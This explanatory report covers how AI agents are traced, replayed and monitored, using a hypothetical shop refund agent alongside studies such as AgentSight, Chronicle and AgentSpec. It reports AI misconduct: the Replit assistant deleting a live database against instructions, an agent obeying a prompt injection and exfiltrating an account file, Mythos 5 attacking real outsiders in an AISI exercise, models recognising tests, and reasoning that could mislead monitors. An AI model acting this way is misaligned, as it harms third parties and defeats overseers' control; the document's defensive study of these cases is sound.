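The names in this example come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the span for a whole agent run, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers steps such as tool calls and document retrieval. If every tool uses the same names, a team can search traces from several agents at once and change its tracing product with less rewriting.

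The conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the AI-gateway company TrueFoundry, reports that on 21 August the new repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. Recording software built on version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old names until a developer opts in to the new ones, so two libraries in one agent can use different names for the same thing. If an upgrade renames a field, an alarm that searches for the old name will stop finding anything. The shop can avoid mistaking this for a change in its agent by recording the conventions' version in its manifest.

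Recording model calls takes little setup. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, shows that one line of Python is enough for calls made through OpenAI's library. Recording tool calls takes more work because tools often run in the team's own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any tool that the automatic recording doesn't cover.

### What the standard fields leave out

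Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that OpenTelemetry's spans don't record the reasoning behind a choice or the age of the memories an agent uses. In their example, an agent reads an out-of-date memory at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18.

Suppose the refund agent keeps a note from last January that a customer has 60 days to return presents. That seasonal exception has ended, but in December the agent uses the note to approve a refund after 45 days. According to Wang, the conventions now cover memory operations, so a span can show that the agent read the note. An engineer would also need the note's date to see what went wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing, recommends storing when a memory was created or updated, what evidence supported it, whether that evidence still holds and whether later observations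 replaced it.

An agent's reasons are hard to record. The trace shows that the agent called `pay_refund` after `read_policy`, but the order of the calls doesn't show that the policy led to the payment. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasons from its recorded state.

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, checked how much of a decision a reader could reconstruct from example traces in six formats, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Completeness scores ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the agent's reasoning was the only gap that didn't depend on the format. Solozobov designed the scoring scheme, classified the traces alone and used one made-up example per format, so the percentages are no basis for choosing a vendor. In the study's real case, from July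 2025, the coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Investigators can establish that the assistant acted, but perhaps not on whose authority or why.

### Recording inside the agent's program

One way to record an agent is to add code to the program that runs it. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that does this without changing the agent's code. When the program starts, the package replaces each public function of the agent with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a "start" event, runs the original function, and writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the function fails, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the error on as usual.

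AgentTrace sorts its events into three groups:

| Group | What the package records | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Calls to the agent's functions, with their duration and status | `pay_refund` finished in 1.3 seconds |
| Cognitive | Prompts, replies and any reasoning the model returns in a marked section | "Delivered 12 days ago, so within the limit" |
| Contextual | Requests to websites, databases and files | A query to the orders database |

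The cognitive group supplies some of the missing reasons for an agent's choices, but only if the provider returns the model's reasoning. That reasoning may differ from what actually led to the choice. AlSayyad and colleagues call the package's overhead low but report no measurements of it, and they don't test whether engineers find more faults with the package.

Code inside the agent's program generally can't record what other programs do. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for running scripts, so that the agent can prepare a monthly report on refunds. The two kinds of recording might contain:

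```text
Inside the application:   execute_tool run_script {file: report.py} > success

Operating system:         start python3 report.py
                          open customers.csv
                          connect to 203.0.113.7
```

The first record does not show that the script opened the customer list or contacted another computer. *Agent-Warden* (2026) warns that application traces may omit the work of processes without recording code, such as compiled programs and scripts the agent has written.

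### Recording at the operating system

The operating system records those actions but not the reason for them. The connection in the example would look the same whether the address belonged to the shop's own reporting service or to a thief.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to solve this by recording the agent's conversation with its model as well. Their system uses eBPF, a feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each program for safety before running it. AgentSight works in four steps:

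1. It attaches to the functions that an encryption library uses to send and receive data, so it can copy prompts and replies as readable text.
2. It follows the agent's process and every program that process starts, and records the files they open and the connections they make.
3. It links these actions to the model's replies using three clues: which program started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a command, file name or web address from the reply appears in the action.
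4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, with instructions to look for security problems and explain them.

Zheng and colleagues measured the extra time on three jobs that Claude Code carried out, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
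| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. A coding agent's running time varies between attempts, and the paper doesn't report by how much, so three runs can't establish these differences precisely. They suggest that the added running time is small. The figures don't include the price of the second model.

The paper also has three case studies. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command, read a file that lists the computer's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second case, a research agent using GPT-4o mini kept repeating a web search with invalid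 arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, AgentSight recorded six coding agents working together. They sometimes delayed each other because they needed the same locked files.

These are demonstrations on single cases. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model misses an attack or flags a harmless run, so the studies show what people can learn from the records but not how reliable the alarms are.

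The two papers criticise each other's approach. Zheng and colleagues consider recording inside the application brittle, because agent software changes often and a single shell command can bypass it. AlSayyad and colleagues object that system-level recording captures little of the agent's intent. Neither group ran both methods on the same agent. Recording inside the application should cover nearly everything done by a shop's refund agent that can only call five fixed tools. An agent that writes and runs its own programs also needs system-level recording. Neither method covers what happens on another company's computers, so the shop still has to check the payment system to see whether the money moved.

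### How much of the agent's work reaches the record

Surveys of tracing don't measure what share of agents' actions is recorded. LangChain's survey counted the respondents who could inspect individual steps. The papers on AgentTrace and AgentSight don't measure the share recorded either.

The shop can estimate how many refunds its traces capture by comparing them with a separate record. Suppose the payment system lists 1,000 refunds made with the agent's credentials last month, and 968 of them match a `pay_refund` span. The traces then cover 96.8% of refunds. The other 32 are worth investigating, because the agent may have issued them through a route that isn't recorded.

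Some spans are lost because teams choose not to make the agent wait for the tracing service. Engineers writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, advise teams to hold spans in memory and send them in batches for this reason. If the tracing service is unreachable, the agent keeps working but the team may lose the spans, although AgentTrace falls back to saving them in a file on the same machine. The losses are not random, because a network fault that makes payments time out may also cut off the tracing service. The missing traces could therefore be the ones the shop most needs. The shop could require the agent to save a record before each payment, but then a fault in the recording system would stop all refunds.

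The recorded parts can also be hard to join. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) notes that common tracing systems don't by default connect one developer's sessions in different coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem within a single system at IBM, where each agent wrote its own log, so following one request meant joining several. Passing a shared trace ID from agent to agent would make the logs easier to join.

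### Storage, sampling and privacy

Full traces are large because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose the refund agent's first model call contains 3,000 tokens and each later call adds 300. Over five calls, the inputs total 18,000 tokens, although the conversation is only 4,200 tokens long. Over 50 calls, the recorded inputs would be about 29 times as long as the conversation.

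Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions records no instructions, inputs or outputs by default. A team can choose to record them in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing environments and other places where volume and privacy are manageable. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the span. The team can then let many engineers see the timings but only a few read what customers wrote.

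Sampling reduces storage by keeping some traces and deleting the rest. If the shop keeps a random 5% and in one month the agent pays ten customers twice, the chance of keeping at least one of those ten traces is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The shop would do better to keep every run in which the agent moved money and sample those in which it only answered questions. The harness can apply this rule only after the run, because nobody knows at the start whether the agent will move money.

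Traces also bring together data that the company would otherwise keep separate. The refund agent's traces contain names, addresses and complaints. *Tracing the Messy Middle* notes that a coding agent's traces can contain private source code, passwords and unreleased features, which a company may not be able to send to a central tracing service. AgentSight copies text from encrypted connections, and Zheng and colleagues don't describe any step that removes secrets from it. CNCF's engineers recommend removing sensitive data before anything enters the log, because many people may search the log after an incident.

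Removing too much personal data from a trace makes it useless for testing. If the software replaces every customer number with the same word, nobody can check whether the agent paid the customer whose identity it had confirmed. Replacing each number with its own consistent code, such as "customer A", keeps that check possible. Even then, an order number or an unusual complaint may identify the person, so the shop still needs limits on who can read traces and how long it keeps them.

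### Full replay and cut-point replay

A trace describes a failure but doesn't make it happen again, and a rerun may take a different path.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a recording system that deals with this by storing responses for later use. Developers mark the points where a new run could differ from the old one, such as model calls, tool calls and choices of what to do next. Each time the agent passes one of these points, Chronicle stores the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers repeated calls, so the second call to the model is `agent[2]`.

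In a full replay, Chronicle returns the stored output at every marked point, so only the code between the model and tool calls runs. After an engineer rewrites the harness, a full replay can show whether the new version still reads an old model reply correctly. It can't test a change to a tool, because the tool never runs.

In a cut-point replay, the engineer chooses which steps to run with new code, and Chronicle supplies the others from the record. Chawla and Koul's main example is a trading agent. A customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent treated 1,000 as the number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth. Developers then added a limit on the value of an order. The test works like this:

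| Step | Recorded run | Replay with the old tool | Replay with the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent[1]` | Requests a sale of 1,000 | From the record | From the record |
| `place_order[1]` | Sells 1,000 shares | Runs and sells 1,000 shares | Runs and refuses the order |
| `agent[2]` | Responds to the result | Runs | Runs |
| Test result | | Fail | Pass |

Because `agent[1]` comes from the record, the tool receives the dangerous request on every replay, whereas an ordinary rerun might not produce it. The tool should be connected to a sandbox, because a replay with the old code could otherwise sell real shares.

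This test shows that the limit blocks the order, but not whether the agent would still confuse dollars with shares, because the confused request is part of the recording. To test a new prompt meant to prevent the mistake, the developers would have to run `agent[1]` many times with a real model.

### Chronicle's results

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents, including the trade, a refund whose amount came from the order number, and the deletion of a live file. In all six, the old code failed the cut-point test, while the corrected code and a harmless edit both passed. Twenty full replays gave identical results. Recording added 23 microseconds per step. With a real model running on a laptop, the difference in response time was too small to distinguish from normal variation.

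They then used mutation testing on the corrected tools, with 192 small changes such as an altered comparison or number:

| Changes to the tools | Number |
|---|---|
| Caught by the cut-point tests | 51 |
| Altered only output that the test ignores, such as a status label | 31 |
| Made no difference on the recorded input | 110 |
| Total | 192 |

The tests therefore caught 51 (62%) of the 82 changes that affected behaviour on the recorded input. None of the changes they missed let the recorded unsafe action through. The 110 changes show the limit of a test built from one incident. For example, if a change raised the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, a test that replays a $4,471 refund would still pass, even though the agent could now pay $1,500 without approval.

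A comparison test that took every response from the record caught none of the 192 faults, because it never ran the altered tools. An ordinary test that calls the order tool with the number 1,000 would be a harder comparison, since it could have caught many of the same faults, but Chawla and Koul don't report one. Chronicle's advantages over such a test are that the inputs come from a real run, so nobody has to write them, and that the later steps also run.

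Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the corrections and the checks together, and they say the results validate the mechanism but don't measure how many faults it would find in general. All six incidents used scripted stand-ins instead of models, so identical replays were to be expected. Each agent took only three steps, with no loops or retries.

Chronicle also can't yet reproduce an error from the original run when it replays that tool's response from the record. The shop would therefore have to add its own simulated timeout to its double-payment test.

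### When the agent leaves the recorded path

A recorded response is valid only as an answer to the request that produced it. Suppose a customer returns two items from separate orders. In the recording, the agent looks up order 1041, for $80 headphones, and then order 1042, for a $30 cable. A new version of the agent looks them up in the opposite order:

```text
New agent asks for:    order 1042        order 1041
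Record supplies:       order 1041, $80   order 1042, $30
```

Chronicle matches responses to calls by name and number, so the first lookup gets the first stored answer. The agent now has the wrong price for each item and may fail the test, although it would have handled the real orders correctly. Chronicle stops with an error if the agent calls a recorded tool more or fewer times than in the recording, but both runs here make two lookups. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this check misses changes of order and say that a check on the sequence of calls would be easy to add.

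Matching stored answers to the exact arguments would solve the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help if the new agent looked up a third order, because the record contains no answer for it. It would also fail when the same request should get a different answer later. After a refund, `look_up_order` should show the refund, but if the new agent checks the order only after issuing it, the agent will get the answer recorded before the refund.

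Longer runs are more likely to leave the recorded path. If a new version has a 95% chance of repeating each recorded choice, it will follow a run of five choices to the end 77% of the time, but a run of 20 choices only 36% of the time. Replay is therefore most useful for testing changes to tools and harness code, where the model's choices can stay fixed, and less useful for testing a new model or prompt, which changes those choices.

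Tools that run live can also make a replay go wrong if they depend on something outside the recording, such as today's date. The shop can record the date as another input.

The replay should stop when the agent makes a call that has no response in the recording, because anything after that would rest on false information. The shop can instead let the new agent continue in a sandbox built from the recording, where the tools respond to any call, but the shop then needs to do repeated runs again.

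## Judging behaviour while the agent is in use

A trace alone doesn't show whether a run was good, and a live customer's request comes with no reference answer. Judging live runs without a reference answer is called online evaluation.

### Rules, judges, complaints and counts

Rules that don't depend on knowing the right answer work on live runs as well as on tests. For example, a program can verify that every payment has a completed identity check, using almost no computation.

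LLM judges cost more than rules and make the mistakes described earlier, so teams usually run them on a sample. If the refund agent handled 225 requests a day and a judge read 5% of them, a fault that affects 1% of runs would appear in the sample about once every nine days. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, suggest combining random sampling with closer inspection whenever something unusual happens.

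Customers' complaints can reveal faults that nobody wrote a rule for. Less direct signs of dissatisfaction can too, such as when a customer asks the same question three times and then demands a human.

Counts of retries, loops and refusals come directly from the spans. These events aren't necessarily faults. For example, the agent should refuse a refund after 45 days. But a change in the count is worth investigating. Moshkovich and Zeltyn list four warning signs in such numbers: crossing a preset limit, taking an unusual value, shifting to a new level and changing in pattern. Their paper describes a framework but doesn't measure how many faults it finds.

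### Checks that report and checks that stop

A check can stop a payment only if it runs after the model chooses the payment tool and before the tool runs. A later check can only report the payment. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend sending every tool call, request for credentials and outgoing message through a checkpoint that the agent cannot switch off. Fixed rules at the checkpoint block clearly forbidden actions, while a second monitor looks for sequences of ordinary steps that together don't fit the task. The response should grow with the risk, from extra logging, to a pause or a request for human approval, to isolating the whole system.

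Mistakes matter more in a check that blocks actions than in one that only reports them. A false report takes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a false block denies a customer a valid refund. A check that blocks actions also has to be fast, because the customer is waiting.

### AgentSpec's run-time rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules of this kind. Their example makes an agent ask before it sends money to anyone outside the user's family. A version for the refund agent might be:

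```text
rule @approve_large_refund
trigger
    pay_refund
check
    amount_above_200
    !approved_by_staff
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. If every condition under "check" is true (the exclamation mark means "not"), the software carries out the step under "enforce". Here it asks a person, but it could also stop the run, carry out a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. AgentSpec can step in before an action, after the action's result arrives, or when the agent finishes.

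The researchers tested it on three kinds of agent, first with rules they wrote themselves and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model:

| Agent | Risky cases | Researchers' rules | o1's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | Flagged 91% of risky programs | Flagged 87% |
| Controls a robot | 250 | Stopped every hazard | Stopped 96% |
| Drives a car | 8 | Prevented all 8 violations | Prevented 5 |

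The coding agent refused many of the 750 requests and tried to run code in 422 cases. In 58 of those, the code did not contain the fault that the request asked for. The researchers' rules flagged 333 of the other 364, which gives the 91% figure. Most of the misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks secrets indirectly. Human reviewers judged 17% of the flagged programs harmless.

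The 96% figure is doubtful because the paper also reports a recall of 71% for o1's robot rules, which would mean the rules missed nearly three in ten risky cases.

Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent's runs averaged 25 seconds. The rules reduced the robot's success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Wang and colleagues wrote their own rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results show that rules can stop dangers someone has foreseen. Writing good rules is harder than the results suggest. One rule written by o1 banned the robot from pouring any liquid, which also stopped it from watering plants. Another protected only the sensitive files named in its examples.

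Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework that Bhardwaj uses alongside AgentAssay, allows for occasional failures by agents. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), it includes hard and soft conditions and ways for the agent to recover. An agent meets a contract if, over k consecutive observations, it satisfies the conditions at a rate above p and a measure of drift stays below δ. With p at 95% and k at 200, the refund agent could make nine wrong payments and still pass. This standard is useful for conditions such as politeness, but payments also need a rule that blocks every wrong payment.

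### Drift and the cumulative-sum chart

Some changes are too small to notice in any one day's figures. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small differences until they become conspicuous. Each day, an engineer calculates:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − m − k)

Here x is today's figure, m is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. S never falls below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline.

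Suppose the refund agent normally refuses 10% of requests. With 225 requests a day, chance alone gives the daily figure a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The shop wants to detect a rise to 12%, so it sets k to half of that rise, or 1 point, and h to 8:

| Day | Refused | Added to S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9% | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 13% | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 12% | +1 | 3 |
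| 5 | 14% | +3 | 6 |
| 6 | 10% | −1 | 5 |
| 7 | 13% | +2 | 7 |
| 8 | 13% | +2 | 9 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming, so a rule that triggers only when one day exceeds 16%, three standard deviations above the mean, would take about 44 days on average to detect a rise to 12%.

A lower limit detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. If the daily figures are independent and follow a normal distribution, the averages are:

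| Limit (h) | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 months | 6 days |
| 8 | 11 months | 8 days |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 10 days |

Raising the limit from 6 to 10 adds four days of delay and makes false alarms about eight times rarer. That is worthwhile for refusals, but probably not for payments to the wrong person. False alarms also add up across charts. With 20 independent charts at a limit of 8, the shop would get one about every 17 days. Results in practice would probably be worse than those in the table, because live data are rarely independent from day to day. For example, customers who write at weekends may have different problems.

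### Whether the agent, the customers or the tools changed

The chart shows that refusals have risen, but not why. The agent may have become stricter, customers may be making more late claims after Christmas, or the order-lookup tool may be returning wrong delivery dates.

To find out, the shop can run today's agent on stored requests from October, in a sandbox with the old orders and policy text. If it now refuses 13% of them instead of 10%, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, the agent has changed. If it still refuses 10%, the cause is more likely to be the customers or the tools. The shop can then compare some of the tool's delivery dates with the courier's records.

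*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) builds part of this distinction into the rules. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In the paper's refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent pays only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a wrong limit, the record shows a broken assumption rather than a fault by the agent.

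*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of models and users in ChatGPT. The OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its own users and from users of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Because the model and the test system stayed the same, any difference in the rate of misbehaviour came from the conversations. They also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts during those periods, so users may not account for all of that variation. Still, a team that compared only the week before a release with the week after could easily blame the new model for a change it didn't cause.

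### A million runs with 100 bad ones

When faults are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 runs in a million are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 1,700 hours to check them all.

A second review of the flagged runs can help a great deal. The table shows what happens if the reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms and also wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. The last row uses a reviewer that wrongly confirms 20% because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first monitor:

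| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After an independent review | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| After a review with similar mistakes | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

An independent review leaves 181 alarms, which a person could check in about 30 hours. The review misses nine more faults and can't recover the ten that the first monitor missed. It therefore makes sense to let the first stage flag too much.

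Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is reassuring but gives only a rough idea of how many unknown ones the search would catch.

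An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A monitor's catch rate likewise applies only to the runs it checks.

### Models that recognise tests

Live runs can also provide evidence that tests can't. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, repeating the test will make the result more precise but won't correct the error.

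Many tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional evaluations and 5.4% of those from real conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

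The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem when it investigated an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, some AI agents in a cybersecurity exercise acted against real people and organisations outside it. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into someone's software project. AISI (2026) says nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the exercise's limits in nine of 43 runs.

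AISI published its investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in October. The researchers restarted the incident from a summary of the agent's earlier work, with a simulator in place of the internet. They then added facts to the summary showing that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 such additions, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked. It also showed more awareness in its reasoning that the situation might be a test of its alignment.

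The researchers also wrote 100 new scenarios and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

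Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at noticing tests.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed real people were involved. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 described its target as simulated when it was real. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously even when a model says its environment isn't real.

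The newest Claude models show no sign of reversing the trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A judge produced these figures by assessing readings of the model's internal activity. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

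### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder for a model to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used these rates to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, then measured real conversations in the same way.

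The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

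It predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the live one. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

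The researchers work at OpenAI. They updated their method after GPT-5.4's release but finalised the predictions before looking at the real results. The same model graded the predictions and the outcomes, so a fault it can't detect would be missing from both.

GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested at similar rates in these simulated conversations and in real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures.

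Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on the state of the outside world. For its coding agent, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. Without extra information, the simulation was poor. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

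*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses simulation to screen changes to its customer-service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. But the tools in these simulations return invented responses, and Nubank still decides what to deploy based on results with real customers.

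### The objection that monitoring comes too late

The main objection to live monitoring is that it finds harm only after the harm has begun. In AISI's incident, the agents had been acting against real people for days when the security team noticed unusual data transfers. The technical report quoted by Willison dates the agents' activity from 25 to 28 July, and AISI's *Incident Report* dates the team's observation to 28 July.

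Checks that run before an action, such as AgentSpec's, can prevent harm, but only from dangers that someone foresaw. A model that judges actions by the agent's reasoning can also be misled. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a similar incident at Anthropic, such reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitor from flagging the run. A rule that compares the action's target with a list of permitted targets doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons.

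Another reply is that many faults do their damage through repetition. If the refund agent starts overpaying on 1% of its 225 daily requests, finding the fault after eight days rather than a year means about 18 wrong payments instead of about 820. The shop can also hold each refund for a few hours before paying it, so that a slower check can still cancel it.

These replies don't help when a single action does serious and permanent damage, such as publishing a customer's medical records. The agent should not be able to take such actions. AISI has similarly concluded that its own test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

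## What a trace can explain about an agent's actions

When a run goes wrong, people usually want to know what the agent did, which step caused the failure and why the model chose that step. A complete trace shows what the agent did and helps an engineer look for the step that caused the failure, but it may not show why the model chose it.

Suppose a customer orders headphones for $80 and a cable for $30, then writes that the headphones arrived broken. The refund agent pays $110:

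```text
1  verify_customer            > confirmed
2  look_up_order 1041         > headphones $80, cable $30
3  read_policy, page 1 of 2   > refunds within 30 days of delivery
4  pay_refund $110            > paid
5  reply                      > "Your refund is on its way."
```

Page 2 of the policy, which the agent never opened, limits refunds to the damaged items.

If the shop recorded the arguments of each call, the trace shows that the agent paid $30 too much. The wrong amount first appears at step 4, but the agent might have paid the right amount if it had read both pages at step 3. The trace doesn't show why the model produced $110. It may have treated the refund as covering the whole order, or treated both items as broken.

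### Finding the decisive step

Failure attribution means finding the step that caused a failure and, in a system of several agents, the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. The paper defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which a correct action would have led to success.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the earliest point at which it became inevitable. If the shop had a second agent check payments and it approved the $110, the failure would be attributed to that check, because the shop could still have avoided the mistake until then. The two definitions can therefore attribute the same failure to different steps of a run.

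The usual method is to have a person or an LLM judge read the trace. For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had four experts mark the errors in 148 traces of agents that researched questions or fixed software. The experts took 30 to 40 minutes per trace and marked 841 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces for identifying both the type and location of an error. For location alone, it scored 55% and 24%. The software traces were too long for three of the models to process.

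Those models date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The task also includes minor formatting mistakes, so even a complete list of errors would not show which one caused the failure.

Chen and colleagues gave judges the correct answer to each task and asked them to find the decisive step in 220 failed runs. The best method that only read the traces found the right step 30.3% of the time and the right agent or component 65.9% of the time. Without the correct answer, the same method found the right step 26.1% of the time. With the answer but without the inputs to each step, it found the right step 19% of the time, so the shop should store those inputs.

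Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the human labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 cases from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

### Changing one step and running the agent again

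In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished run. A stronger test is to change one step, let the agent continue from there and see whether the outcome changes. This is similar to cut-point replay, except that the engineer changes the agent's action instead of a tool.

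For the $110 refund, the shop can restore a sandbox to the moment before step 3, supply both pages of the policy and let the agent continue. Suppose the agent then pays the right amount in nine of ten reruns. The shop also needs ten reruns in which the agent sees only page 1, as it did originally. If the agent pays correctly in one of those, the missing page contributed to the failure, but if it does so in eight, the original mistake was mostly chance.

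DoVer automates this kind of test for teams of agents. It divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a model suggests which step was faulty and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. The agents then continue from a saved state. Ma, Zhang and colleagues reran the agents three times with each edit. The agents succeeded in 18% to 28% of reruns on general assistant tasks and 49% on mathematics problems. These figures may include runs that would have succeeded on another try without the edit.

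A failed rerun doesn't always disprove the diagnosis. On the assistant tasks, 29% to 67% of the diagnoses remained inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web-browsing agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

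*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the result of the rerun to revise the diagnosis. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same judge model. The gains were largest on traces of structured tool use.

### A benchmark that scores repairs

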